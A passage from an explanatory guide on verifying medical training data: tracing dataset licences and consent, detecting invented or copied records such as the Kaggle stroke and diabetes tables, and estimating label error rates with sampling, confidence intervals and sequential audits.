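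These figures need careful reading because they count a blank label as an error if the dataset's makers had chosen a licence, and also as "too permissive" if that licence forbids commercial use. A buyer is more likely to want to know how far to trust a particular label, which they can judge from the audit's counts for Hugging Face.

| What Hugging Face listed | Traced licence allows commercial use | Traced licence forbids it | No licence found |
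|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed (462 datasets) | 176 (38%) | 122 (26%) | 164 (35%) |
| No licence (1,289 datasets) | 677 (53%) | 217 (17%) | 395 (31%) |

A label that allowed commercial use was right less than two times in five. But more than half of the datasets without a label turned out to allow commercial use, so a company that avoided all of them would have lost a lot of usable data. Some of the 122 cases are debatable, because Mahari and colleagues treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing ones, as a non-commercial licence. These terms are a contract and may not bind people who got the text from someone else.

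More recent audits are larger and rely mainly on software. Licence labels are still often missing. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count in which 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence tag. That count included obscure datasets, so it doesn't show that labelling got worse among popular ones.

A dataset can have the correct licence label but lack the licence text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 1,015 datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences, which allow almost any use if people keep the licence text and copyright notice. Only 3.5% of the datasets included the text, and 2.3% included both the text and the notice. They argue that users who can't pass on the notices may fall outside the licence. Missing text is less worrying than an uploader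 who had no right to choose the licence, but it is still worth taking a minute to save a dated copy of the licence page and any notices.

### How licences and consent pass from copy to copy

People who repackage data can't pass on more rights than they received. A new license covers at most their own additions, and the original owner's terms still apply to the rest. Consent is separate from copyright, and a patient who agrees to one use of a photograph or record has not agreed to every later use.

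One set of medical photographs shows how the record of where data came from and who may use it can get lost. A paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association* included pictures of facial paralysis, several of them apparently of a minor. The journal's policy forbids reuse without the association's written permission. Someone put the pictures into a Kaggle dataset called "Facial droop and facial paralysis image". Researchers then trained a model to detect strokes on Kaggle images, including these, and published it in *Scientific Reports*, although many of the people pictured had Bell's palsy, a different condition.

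Adrian Barnett, a medical statistician, used a reverse image search to match four of the pictures to the dental paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*. He said that the paper's authors had the girl's consent and had not expected her picture to spread online. *Scientific Reports* retracted the stroke paper on 29 June 2026. Kaggle did not act on Barnett's complaint that the dataset was scientific nonsense, but removed it by July, after the dental journal complained about copyright. The dataset's page now shows only an error message, so a team with a copy would not learn there why the dataset was removed.

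Some collectors try to prevent this by controlling access. MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital, is open only to credentialed users who accept a data-use agreement, as *i2b2-ML* explains. If a supplier offered MIMIC-IV records under a permissive licence, the team should suspect that someone had broken the agreement.

Mixing data from several sources makes the problem worse, since the team has to satisfy the terms of every source at once. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, turned this into a formula. They score each dataset, and everything that went into making it, from 1 (riskiest) to 5 on criteria such as the right to modify the data. The score for the whole is

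R = Σ w(c) × min R(c, d)

where R(c, d) is the score of ingredient d on criterion c, w(c) is the weight of that criterion, and the minimum is over all the ingredients and the dataset itself. If three sources score 5, 4 and 1 on the right to modify, the mixture gets 1, however small the third source is.

Kim and colleagues at LG AI Research built an AI system that traces a dataset's sources from page to page. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences allowed commercial use, only 605 (21%) still had an acceptable risk once the system traced their sources. One of the others was UltraFeedback, which has a permissive licence but contains output from GPT-4 and material derived from web crawls. The 21% depends on a cautious scoring system that puts both kinds of material in the highest risk class, so it doesn't mean a court would forbid commercial use of the other 79%.

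Tracing is slow for people. In a test on 216 datasets, lawyers took about 40 minutes per dataset, and their lists of ingredients overlapped 64% with a list agreed by experts. The LG system took 53 seconds per dataset and reached 81%. Two general chatbots from 2024 scored below 30%, but current models are far more capable. A team could reasonably have a current model draft the chain, then check each link by hand.

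A dataset's licence restrictions rarely carry through to the applications built from it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that only 3.9% of links from a share-alike dataset led to a share-alike model, and that non-commercial terms carried over in 20.7% of links from datasets that had them. *Don't Trust the Label*, by the same group, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive terms carried through to the application in 95.1% of cases and share-alike terms in 4.7%.

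A changed licence label does not always mean a breach. An application's licence may cover only its own code, and whether training a model on data needs the owner's permission depends partly on fair use, which US courts decide case by case. The chains also include only models whose makers declared their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Still, the figures are a good reason not to infer a dataset's terms from the licence of a model trained on it.

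How a company obtained its data can matter even if the training was lawful. Jewitt and colleagues recount *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026.

### When the trail ends

The team's options depend on what it can't trace. If it knows the original source but can't identify an intermediate copy, the easiest solution is to get the data directly from the source and discard the copy it has. If only part of a mixed dataset is untraceable, the team can leave that part out, as long as the file shows where each record came from.

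Experts disagree about what is allowed when a dataset's origin is known but it has no licence. Mahari and colleagues argue that makers who attached no licence have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as open to commercial use, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. Jewitt and colleagues start from copyright law, under which the owner keeps all rights until they grant some. For a commercial medical product, the second view is safer to plan around, and emailing the makers may settle the question.

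Putting a stricter licence on a dataset doesn't resolve missing permissions for the material in it. AboutCode, a project that catalogues licence texts, lists one for a dataset that combines permissively licensed material with data that had no explicit licence. The licence therefore limits the whole dataset to research and non-commercial use. This is more careful than calling everything free to use, but the dataset's makers can't grant permission even for research if the owners never gave it to them.

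If nobody can establish where the records came from, the team should not use them to make claims about patients. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* used 1,000 records only as a benchmark for comparing methods, because the researchers couldn't find out whether the records were real, partly synthetic or entirely synthetic. This narrower use is sensible as long as nobody later presents the resulting model as a clinical tool.

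A supplier may offer a written guarantee instead of evidence. The guarantee can help the team recover its costs if the claim is false, but it doesn't confirm an unknown link in the data's history.

### The two hospital networks

The team writes to both networks at addresses listed on the networks' own websites. Network A replies with the date of its extract, the number of patients and the list of columns. These all match the supplier's account, so the team marks this link as confirmed.

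Network B answers that it can't find any release to a company of that name. The supplier could have made up the source, or the clerk could have searched for the wrong thing. The team leaves the link marked as unknown, gets the extract's date and reference number from the supplier, and includes them in a second request. This time the network finds the release, filed under the name of a research project, and supplies its own patient count. The team now marks this link as confirmed too, and keeps both replies because someone may later ask why the network didn't find the release the first time.

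The two counts add up to 20,000, and the checksum of the delivered file matches the one the supplier reads out over the phone. So the team has the file the supplier meant to send, with the right number of records. The merge is plausible but unconfirmed, because the supplier could have altered values or replaced some patients with invented ones without changing the total.

The networks' replies also don't establish who may use the records. Both confirmed that they released an extract, but a hospital may release data for research without allowing a company to resell it or train a commercial model on it. The team asks each network for the clause that covers these uses and the basis on which the network shared the patients' records. The team doesn't sign the contract until it has both.

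## Testing whether the records are real

The team can check whether the supplier altered or invented any diabetes records during the merge by looking for patterns that are rare in real patient data. The check takes a few hours with ordinary software, but more than a hundred published medical models were built either without it or despite its results.

### Two Kaggle tables and 125 studies

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Australia, was looking for data on clinical prediction models when he noticed that many patient datasets on Kaggle had no information about where they came from. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) scored two widely used ones, on stroke and diabetes, on nine provenance items from the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline. Both got 0 out of 9, according to the lead researchers' university, QUT (2026).

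The guideline's requirements for data include those below. The right-hand column shows how the stroke table's own description, copied in *Stroke Data*, measures up.

| TRIPOD+AI requirement | The stroke table's description |
|---|---|
| Source, such as a registry or routine care | "Confidential Source" |
| Dates of collection and follow-up | None |
| Setting, with the number and location of clinics | None |
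| Eligibility criteria | None |
| Cleaning and preparation | None |
| Outcome, with the period it covers and the method of assessment | 1 if the patient had a stroke, otherwise 0 |
| How and when staff measured each predictor | Brief definitions, such as "average glucose level in blood" |

The vague outcome definition alone would disqualify the table, since some patients may have had their stroke before the blood test. Most medical AI papers are better documented. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a review of 36 studies, found that nearly all reported their data sources, dates, settings, eligibility criteria and outcome definitions.

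Gibson and colleagues also examined the records and found that the two datasets contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, which Retraction Watch notes is unlikely in real-world patient data. This doesn't prove that anyone invented the patients. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the datasets should be kept out of research and practice because nobody can verify their authenticity. Putting the burden of proof on the collector seems right for medicine, since an honest collector can usually name a hospital and a year in minutes, whereas an outsider may never be able to prove that a table is fake.

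Gibson and colleagues found that 125 prediction-model studies had already used one of the two datasets. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, a medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that the studies came from 32 countries, and that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. Eleven models had become tools with a user interface, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online at the time of the article. No policy document cited any of the studies.

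Kaggle replied that synthetic (computer-generated) data are "entirely legitimate" on its site, but are for benchmarking and development rather than medical decisions. It added that the two tables did not break its terms of service. The general point is fair, but it doesn't fit the stroke table well. Its description mentions a confidential source and restricts the data to educational use, without saying that the records are synthetic, so a reader would naturally assume that they came from a real hospital.

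Journals had retracted seven of the articles by 10 July 2026, according to QUT. According to two of the notices in *Scientific Reports*, the data's "provenance and validity cannot be confirmed". The stroke table stayed on Kaggle, and Retraction Watch reported that summer that researchers were still training models on it.

The problem was even plainer in the facial-paralysis pictures that Kaggle removed after the copyright complaint. The uploader described the folder, called "droopy", as 1,024 images of "different patients". It included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, as well as George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig, who each appeared more than once, often in the same photograph. Anyone who scrolled through the folder could have seen that something was wrong. At least two more papers published in 2026 used the images.

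The researchers noticed these datasets because they looked odd, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. Adrian Barnett, one of Gibson's co-authors, plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the researchers "were just unlucky".

### Tests that anyone can run

Each of these tests can expose some kinds of invented or copied data, but real data can also fail them.

| Test | What it can detect | Innocent explanations |
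|---|---|---|
| Exact and near duplicates | Records copied to make a file look larger | Repeat visits, or patients registered at two hospitals |
| Impossible combinations | Columns that someone filled in separately | Typing errors, or values altered for privacy, like the ages of 300 in PTB-XL |
| Last digits | Numbers that a person made up | Staff who round their readings |
| Correlations | Unrelated columns, or one column calculated from another | A sorting mistake, or a legitimate formula such as body mass index |
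| Missing values | A table that nobody collected in a clinic | A well-run study, or a supplier who deleted incomplete rows |
| Reverse image search | Pictures taken from elsewhere | The hospital published its own photographs |

Two different patients can share an age, a sex and a smoking status, so to check for duplicates the team needs to know how many matches to expect by chance. A file with n records contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 199,990,000 for the diabetes file. The expected number of chance matches is the number of pairs multiplied by p, the probability that two different patients agree in every compared column.

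Suppose the team compares only age in years (60 values), sex (2), urban or rural residence (2), smoking status (3) and high blood pressure (2), which makes 1,440 combinations. If all were equally common, about 139,000 pairs would match by chance, so the team can't learn anything from matches on these columns. Adding body mass index to one decimal place (200 values), blood sugar (100) and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months (40), raises the number of combinations to 1.152 billion and lowers the expected number of chance matches to 0.17. Real measurements cluster around common values, so the true expected number would be somewhat higher. The team finds two matching pairs, which could easily be chance, though three hundred would need an explanation.

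The team has to leave the patient number out of the comparison, since anyone who copies a row can give it a new number. The team should also look for near duplicates, because a forger might copy a row and change one value. Near duplicates occur by chance more often than exact ones. If the team ignores body mass index, for example, the expected number of chance matches rises from 0.17 to about 35.

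If there were 300 pairs, the next step would be to check which hospital network each record came from. Pairs with one record from each network are probably people who used both. Pairs within one network could be repeat visits, a faulty export or padding. Even duplicates that aren't padding matter if the split puts one copy in the training data and the other in the test data.

Duplicates are harder to find among images, since a resized picture has a different checksum from the original. Software can compute a perceptual hash, a code that is similar for pictures that look alike. *Dataset Collections* (2026) explains that many large medical image datasets are collections of older ones, with duplicates and hidden dependencies between them. A team can therefore receive the same genuine scan from two sources under two names.

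**Last digits.** In precise measurements, the last digit is usually spread fairly evenly from 0 to 9, whereas people who make numbers up tend to favour some digits. The usual way to measure the unevenness is the chi-squared statistic,

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

where O is the number of values that end in a given digit and E is the number expected. Take 1,000 blood pressure readings from one clinic, of which 150 end in 0, 130 end in 5 and 90 end in each of the other eight digits. With 100 expected for each digit, χ² = (50² + 30² + 8 × 10²) / 100 = 42. An even spread would give a value above 16.9 only 5% of the time.

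The readings fail the test, but nurses who round to the nearest 5 or 10 would produce the same pattern, and random readings generated by a computer would probably pass. What the score means therefore depends on the equipment. A score of 42 is suspicious if the clinic used a digital monitor that sends its readings straight to the record. If nurses read the pressure from a dial, a perfectly even spread would be stranger than a score of 42.

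**Correlations.** Blood sugar and HbA1c should rise together. For two unrelated columns with 20,000 records, the correlation would fall within about 0.014 of zero 95% of the time (1.96 / √20,000). If blood sugar and HbA1c had a correlation of 0.01 in the file, someone might have generated them separately, or sorted one column in a spreadsheet without the other. A correlation of 0.999 would suggest someone had calculated HbA1c from blood sugar, since real tests don't agree that closely.

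Normal correlations between variables are only weak evidence that records are real, because modern generators learn them from real patients. The accuracy of a model trained on the records is no better a test. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, a simulation study with 12 large datasets, found that hallucinated records could be very common in synthetic health tables. In most cases they did not affect how well the resulting models predicted outcomes, and any harm was negligible.

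**Missing values.** The Kaggle stroke table has 5,110 rows. *Stroke Prediction*, a notebook that analyses the table, dropped every row with an empty cell, which left 4,909. Only 201 patients (3.9%) had a missing value, and it was always body mass index. Every patient had a glucose level, although doctors in routine care don't order that test for everyone.

Counting empty cells can understate how much data is missing, however. The stroke table also uses "Unknown" as a smoking status, which most software counts as a present value. The team should look for such codes before deciding that a table is too complete.

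The choice of columns can also be odd. The genetic disease dataset whose origin researchers couldn't establish has columns for sweat chloride, sickled red blood cells and BRCA1 expression. These relate to cystic fibrosis, sickle-cell disease and cancer, and few clinics would have reason to measure all three in the same patient.

Synthetic records can be too tidy in other ways. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) studied a benchmark built from the output of Synthea, a program that simulates patients, after staff had acted out care scenarios in a records system. It warns that this process can reduce the variety among patients, simplify the pattern of missing data and leave the demographic fields too clean.

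A reverse image search finds only pictures that the search engine has already indexed, so it will return nothing for a newly generated face. It is also unsuitable for confidential patient photographs, which the team shouldn't upload to an outside site.

A careful forger who knows these tests can pass all of them. The team can run a stronger test on the diabetes file if the hospital networks kept a key linking the records to their patients. The team picks 60 records at random and asks the networks whether each patient exists. If 5% of the records were invented, the team would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one. The networks may refuse because of the work involved or the privacy rules. If they agree, the supplier can't prepare for the test, because it doesn't know which records the team will choose.

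### Cleaned, renamed and misdescribed data

The tests work best on a file that nobody has cleaned. *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset*, an entry on the repository Mendeley Data, has the same column descriptions as the Kaggle stroke table, including the misspelt job category "Govt_jov". Searching for an odd spelling like this can turn up copies with different titles. A shared misspelling doesn't show that the rows are the same, so the team would still need to compare them.

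Another entry, *Stroke Smart Healthcare Prediction*, describes a dataset made by merging several Kaggle health tables. Its makers removed duplicates, filled in missing values and standardised the columns. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* repeats much of this description. Cleaning data this way removes the two signs that made Gibson and colleagues suspicious, though it is ordinary preparation for training and the makers may not have meant to hide anything. A team offered a merged table should ask for the original files and test those.

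Genuine records can also end up in papers that misdescribe them. In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, Wolsink (2026) describes finding three papers on detecting lies from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. The researchers had supposedly tested their models on two datasets, but one was Wolsink's and contained no EEG. A decision to retract came three days after a public comment. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) describes another case, in which a journal asked Dorothy Bishop to review a paper and she could tell from the abstract that it used brain scans she had published four years earlier.

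There was nothing wrong with Wolsink's data, so tests for duplicates or strange digits would not have caught her case, but opening the file and looking for the EEG recordings would have. A team that chooses a dataset because of a published result should check that the file contains the measurements the paper describes, and ask the original collector if anything is unclear.

### Why popularity is no evidence

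*Scientific Reports* retracted a paper in April 2026 because its authors couldn't provide information about the provenance or accuracy of their Kaggle data. One of them had defended the data by citing 25 other articles, but those would have been evidence only if their authors had traced the data themselves.

Researchers have kept making this argument even after the data was exposed. In early July 2026, one team defended its use of the stroke table in a new preprint, calling the table "widely adopted" and saying that more than 100 research articles had used it. Retraction Watch points out that the team took this figure from the work that had criticised the table as unreliable.

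Reviews add to the impression of independent support. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, included ten articles that used Kaggle data, three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries. Some Kaggle data may be sound, but ten articles can use far fewer than ten datasets. Barnett calls this a "laundering effect" because few readers of a review check the original data.

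Researchers often choose a dataset because it is free and easy to use. Of the 169 kidney-disease studies covered by *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, 60 used the same file of 400 cases or a direct copy. All 60 trained models to recognise existing disease, and none predicted who would develop it later. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports that 71% of diabetes prediction studies from 2018 to 2023 used the 768 Pima records. This is a problem even if both datasets are real, because a team that wants to predict future illness learns little from how many others used a file for a different purpose.

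One benefit of a dataset's popularity is that more people have had a chance to notice and report its faults. In *Check Out a New Dataset Before Using It*, Reiter describes failing to look for such reports in 2021. He had suggested that a colleague train a model to predict university admissions, and when she found a dataset on Kaggle, he told her it looked fine. After a month, her models were making very strange predictions. Other users had already listed many of the dataset's problems on its Kaggle discussion page, which took less than an hour to check.

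Reiter now recommends reading such pages first, searching the web for other comments, looking through the raw data and building a few simple models to see whether they behave sensibly. He has mixed feelings about relying on well-known datasets, which he thinks are almost certainly better than the average Kaggle dataset, though some have flaws. That seems fair on average, but the stroke table was well known too. A high download count is most useful as a sign that there may be criticism to find.

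### When synthetic data are acceptable

Synthetic data are a reasonable choice when nobody will draw conclusions about real patients from them. A team can use invented records to test its software, teach students or compare two methods. *A synthetic dataset for the exploration of survival and classification models* (Burns, Richardson and Driessens, 2024) provides such records so that health-care analysts can practise predicting heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Unlike the stroke table's description, the paper's title states that the data are synthetic.

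Training a model for use on patients is riskier. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) tested models trained on generated medical images. The generated chest X-rays showed adults, but one of the real test sets included children, who were unlike the patients in the training data. The paper also warns that image generators may link clinical features in stereotyped ways and produce implausible anatomy. Synthetic records can add to real ones in training, but the paper concludes that developers must validate such models on representative real data, and check the results for each relevant subgroup, before clinical use.

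Synthetic data still need privacy and permission checks. According to *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), synthetic medical notes can carry over privacy risks from the real notes behind them, and restrictions on the original data may still apply to the output. A supplier that generates synthetic notes from a hospital's records may therefore still be bound by the hospital's terms.

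Documentation for synthetic data has to explain how the generator worked as well as where the original data came from. *Who’s afraid of synthetic data?* proposes a "synthetic data card" for patients simulated with computer models of tissue, and most of it applies to any synthetic dataset. It records:

- the real datasets, and the periods they cover, that the makers used to calibrate the generator;
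- the version of each model that produced the records;
- the mixture of real and synthetic data used in training, and how much each contributed to performance;
- measures of how realistic, useful, private and fair the data are;
- the intended uses and known limits.

For text from a language model, the card should also include the prompt, the settings and the rules for discarding bad output. According to the survey of clinical communication, few studies report these in enough detail for anyone to repeat the process. *Synthetic artificial intelligence in cardiology* recommends keeping generation logs, because without them nobody can trace how a faulty record came about.

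The same survey argues that text resembling a real patient encounter should carry a synthetic label wherever it circulates. Adding a column that marks each row as real or synthetic is safer, because the column survives when someone renames the file or merges it with another. A note on the download page isn't enough, since copies easily lose their descriptions. The diabetes file has no such column, so the team asks the supplier to state in the contract whether any of the 20,000 records, or any values within them, came from a generator.

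## Auditing a sample for accuracy

A record of a real patient can still have a wrong label. A clerk may have entered a result in the wrong row, or a doctor may have noted a suspected case that later tests ruled out. To estimate how often the diabetes file's labels are wrong, the team compares some of them with a reference source, which is a more trusted record or an expert's judgement. The best source for this file is the patients' full charts at the two hospital networks.

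### What makes a dataset auditable

An audit is possible only if someone can trace each record to its reference source and a competent person has permission to read that source. For the diabetes file, the team again depends on the hospitals' key linking records to patients. The hospitals probably won't let outsiders read charts, but a nurse or doctor who works there could read them and send back only the answers. If the key no longer exists, nobody can check the labels, so the team should ask whether it does before signing the contract.

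Photographs can be just as hard to trace. ImageNet, a well-known collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories, includes a picture of a sidewinder mislabelled "Saharan horned viper". The two snakes look almost identical to a non-expert. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that they settled the species through a reverse image search, which led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

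Reviewers also need a definition of a correct label. The makers of RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco lawsuits, sorted the pages into 16 types such as "letter" and "invoice" but never published what each type included. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had to write the criteria before they could count errors. Scanned cheques, for instance, appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". Larson and Leach assigned cheques to "budget", where they were more common, and so counted every cheque labelled "invoice" as an error. An auditor who assigned cheques to "invoice" would have got a different error rate from the same pages.

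For the diabetes file, the team and a doctor might agree that a patient developed diabetes if the chart has two blood tests above the diagnostic threshold within the five years. They also have to decide what to do with a patient who has only one such test.

### Drawing and checking the sample

The audit has five steps.

1. Let a computer pick records at random from the whole file. The supplier shouldn't choose them, and the first 400 rows may all come from one clinic. Pulling every chart from two convenient clinics saves time, but the formulas below then no longer hold.
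2. Hide the labels from the reviewers. Each reviewer reads the chart and writes down an answer, and someone else compares it with the file afterwards.
3. Allow "can't tell" as an answer and report it separately. In RVL-CDIP, counting the unsettled pages as errors raises the error rate from 10.5% to 11.5%.
4. Have a second reviewer read some of the same charts independently.
5. Compute the label error rate, which is the share of records whose label disagrees with the reference source, and break it down by group and by direction of error.

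Blind checking takes little extra effort and removes a source of bias, since a tired reviewer who sees "no" in the file may stop looking for evidence of "yes". Volkov and colleagues gave their annotators anonymous, optional suggestions from AI models, and warn that even these may have influenced some decisions.

With the chart open, the reviewer can check other columns too, such as blood sugar and its unit, and confirm that the patient exists.

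### How many records to check

The usual formula for the sample size is

n = z² p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the error rate the team expects, e is the margin of error it will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the team expects 5% of labels to be wrong and wants to be within 2 percentage points, it needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² = 456 records. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many, about 1,825. If the team has no idea what to expect, it can use p = 0.5, which gives the largest possible answer, 2,401.

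The size of the file hardly affects the sample size needed. Correcting for the 20,000 records in the diabetes file reduces the sample from 456 records to 446, and for a file of two million the sample would still be 456.

Suppose the hospitals agree to review 400 charts and find 20 wrong labels, an error rate of 5.0%. The team should report this with a confidence interval, a range made by a method that captures the true value a stated share of the time. The simplest method, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that it captures the true value less reliably than textbooks suggest. With one error in 50 records, it runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, although an error rate can't be negative. For small samples they recommend the Wilson interval or a similar one called the Jeffreys interval. The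 Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is now the error rate in the sample. For one error in 50 it gives 0.4% to 10.5%, and for 20 in 400 it gives 3.3% to 7.6%. If the team had set a pass mark of 5% before the audit, the file would just meet it, but the true rate could easily be on the wrong side.

An audit that finds no errors also needs a confidence interval. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three", for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If an audit finds no errors in 300 records, the error rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, or 200 wrong labels in the diabetes file.

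### Breaking down the errors

Of the 400 charts, 300 are from urban patients and 100 are from rural patients, the same proportions as in the file, but the errors are split very differently between the two groups.

| Place | Charts | Wrong labels | Error rate | 95% interval | "No" should be "yes" | "Yes" should be "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 300 | 9 | 3% | 1.6% to 5.6% | 5 | 4 |
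| Rural | 100 | 11 | 11% | 6.3% to 18.6% | 8 | 3 |
| All | 400 | 20 | 5% | 3.3% to 7.6% | 13 | 7 |

The 5% average combines a 3% error rate for urban patients with an 11% rate for rural patients. If these sample rates hold for the whole file, about 450 of the 15,000 urban labels and 550 of the 5,000 rural labels are wrong, so rural patients make up a quarter of the file but account for more than half of the errors. The average also depends on the file's mix of patients. In the region, which is 40% rural, the same rates would give an average of 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 11% = 6.2%.

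The direction of the errors also matters. In the urban sample, five missed cases and four false ones nearly cancel out, so the number of cases is about right even though nine labels are wrong. In the rural sample, the labels miss eight cases and add three, so they understate the share of patients with diabetes by five percentage points, and a model would learn to underestimate the risk for rural patients.

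With only 100 rural charts, the rural error rate could be from 6% to 19%. To get within 2 points of an 11% rate, the team would need about 940 rural charts. If it oversamples rural patients, it has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of the file when it computes the overall rate. Otherwise the extra rural errors would inflate the overall rate.

Label error rates can vary widely between categories in the same dataset. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP for Larson and Leach. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters. Of the mislabelled letters that reviewers could assign to a better category, 84% were memos. A developer could use the labels almost as they are to train a model to recognise résumés, but would have to relabel the data before training one to separate letters from memos.

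The RVL-CDIP audit also exposed a limit of sampling. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which pages are drawn, but not for mistakes that reviewers make throughout. In an earlier check of 16,000 training pages, the same group had found that 8.1% had wrong labels, or 9.8% when pages with more than one valid label were included. Their full review of the training data put these figures at 9.0% and 10.5%. Both gaps are larger than the 0.4 points or so that chance would explain. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline pages, and that some patterns only become visible across thousands of examples.

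### Stopping an audit early

Expert review is expensive, so a team would like to check records one at a time and stop once the estimate is precise enough. However, an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. If the team recomputes the interval after every record and stops at a convenient moment, it will miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) developed ATLAS, a method that solves this problem and also chooses which records to check.

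1. Divide the records into groups by their label and, if useful, by another column linked to errors.
2. Predict each group's error rate. The prediction starts at 50% and changes only as audit results come in.
3. Choose a group at random, with better odds for groups that contribute more to the remaining uncertainty.
4. Have an expert check one random record from that group.
5. Update the estimate of the overall error rate.
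6. Recompute the interval, and stop if it is narrow enough.

In the third step, a group's priority is M√(r(1 − r)), where M is the number of unchecked records in the group and r is its predicted error rate. In a simplified example that splits the diabetes file into two groups, the priority is 2,559 for urban patients (15,000 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) and 1,564 for rural patients (5,000 × √(0.11 × 0.89)). By priority alone, 38% of the checks would go to rural patients. ATLAS makes 30% of its choices in proportion to group size, in case the predictions are poor, which lowers the rural share to 34%. The rural share would be 25% in an ordinary random sample.

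Checking more rural records would normally inflate the overall rate. The fifth step prevents this by computing

Z = current estimate + M/(Nπ) × (result − r)

where N is the number of records in the file, π is the probability of choosing that group, and the result is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Dividing by π gives each check less weight if its group had a high chance of selection. Any single Z is very noisy, but its average is the true error rate even if the predictions are bad. Bad predictions only make the audit longer.

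The sixth step uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true error rate with a stated probability, so the team can stop checking at any point. It works like gambling. For each possible error rate, say 5%, two imaginary gamblers start with $1 each. One bets that the true rate is higher than 5%, and the other bets that it is lower. If the rate really is 5%, the bets are fair, and each gambler has at most a 2.25% chance of ever reaching $44. When either gambler reaches $44, ATLAS rules out 5%. The rates that haven't been ruled out form the 95.5% confidence interval.

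Lin and colleagues tested ATLAS on four datasets that already had corrected labels, so they could replay each audit 100 times. The table gives the median number of checks needed to get within 2 percentage points of the true error rate.

| Dataset | Earlier confidence sequence | ATLAS, random choice of records | ATLAS, with priorities | Ordinary sample of fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife (33,403 labels) | 4,021 | 814 | 603 | 1,481 |
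| CIFAR-10N (50,000 small images) | 4,035 | 980 | 790 | 1,434 |
| ReImageNet (30,908 photographs) | 2,216 | 1,539 | 1,394 | 748 |
| CleanCoNLL (301,353 words from news text) | 435 | 293 | 281 | 119 |

Most of the improvement on the Kenyan data came from better statistical methods rather than from how records were chosen, since ATLAS needed only 814 checks even when records were picked at random. The figures in the last column are somewhat optimistic because they apply only if the auditor already knows how much the errors vary. Even so, a fixed sample needed fewer checks on two of the four datasets, so being able to stop at any time can mean doing more checks.

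Priorities matter more when some errors have worse consequences than others. The Kenyan labels name the animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Landowners in such projects can earn biodiversity credits, and their payment depends partly on a diversity score. The score rises with the number of species and how evenly the sightings are spread among them. Confusing two common, closely related species barely changes the score, but labelling a cow as a lion adds a rare animal. The original labels gave a score of 8.16, and the experts' corrections reduced it to 4.94. ATLAS can prioritise the groups whose corrections would change the score most. When it did, it needed a median of 1,625 checks to estimate the score within 5%, compared with 2,550 when it chose at random.

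A variant that relies on a statistical model of the errors needed only 250 checks for the same score. Its interval contained the true score at the stopping point in 96 of 100 runs. It did so at every step in only 71 runs, so the variant doesn't offer the same guarantee.

Lin and colleagues note that prioritizing checks helps little when errors are spread evenly, and that their method treats the expert's answer as correct. The diabetes team can reasonably use an ordinary random sample for 400 charts and a yes-or-no label. ATLAS would be more attractive if each check required a new blood test.

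### Letting a model find suspicious labels

The automotive engineer mentioned earlier used a model's largest errors to find wrong labels. The best-known method of this kind is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang released as free software (*Confident Learning*, 2019).

1. Divide the records into, say, five parts. Train a model on four and predict the fifth, and repeat until every record has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
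2. For each label, average the probability that the model gives to it across the records that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
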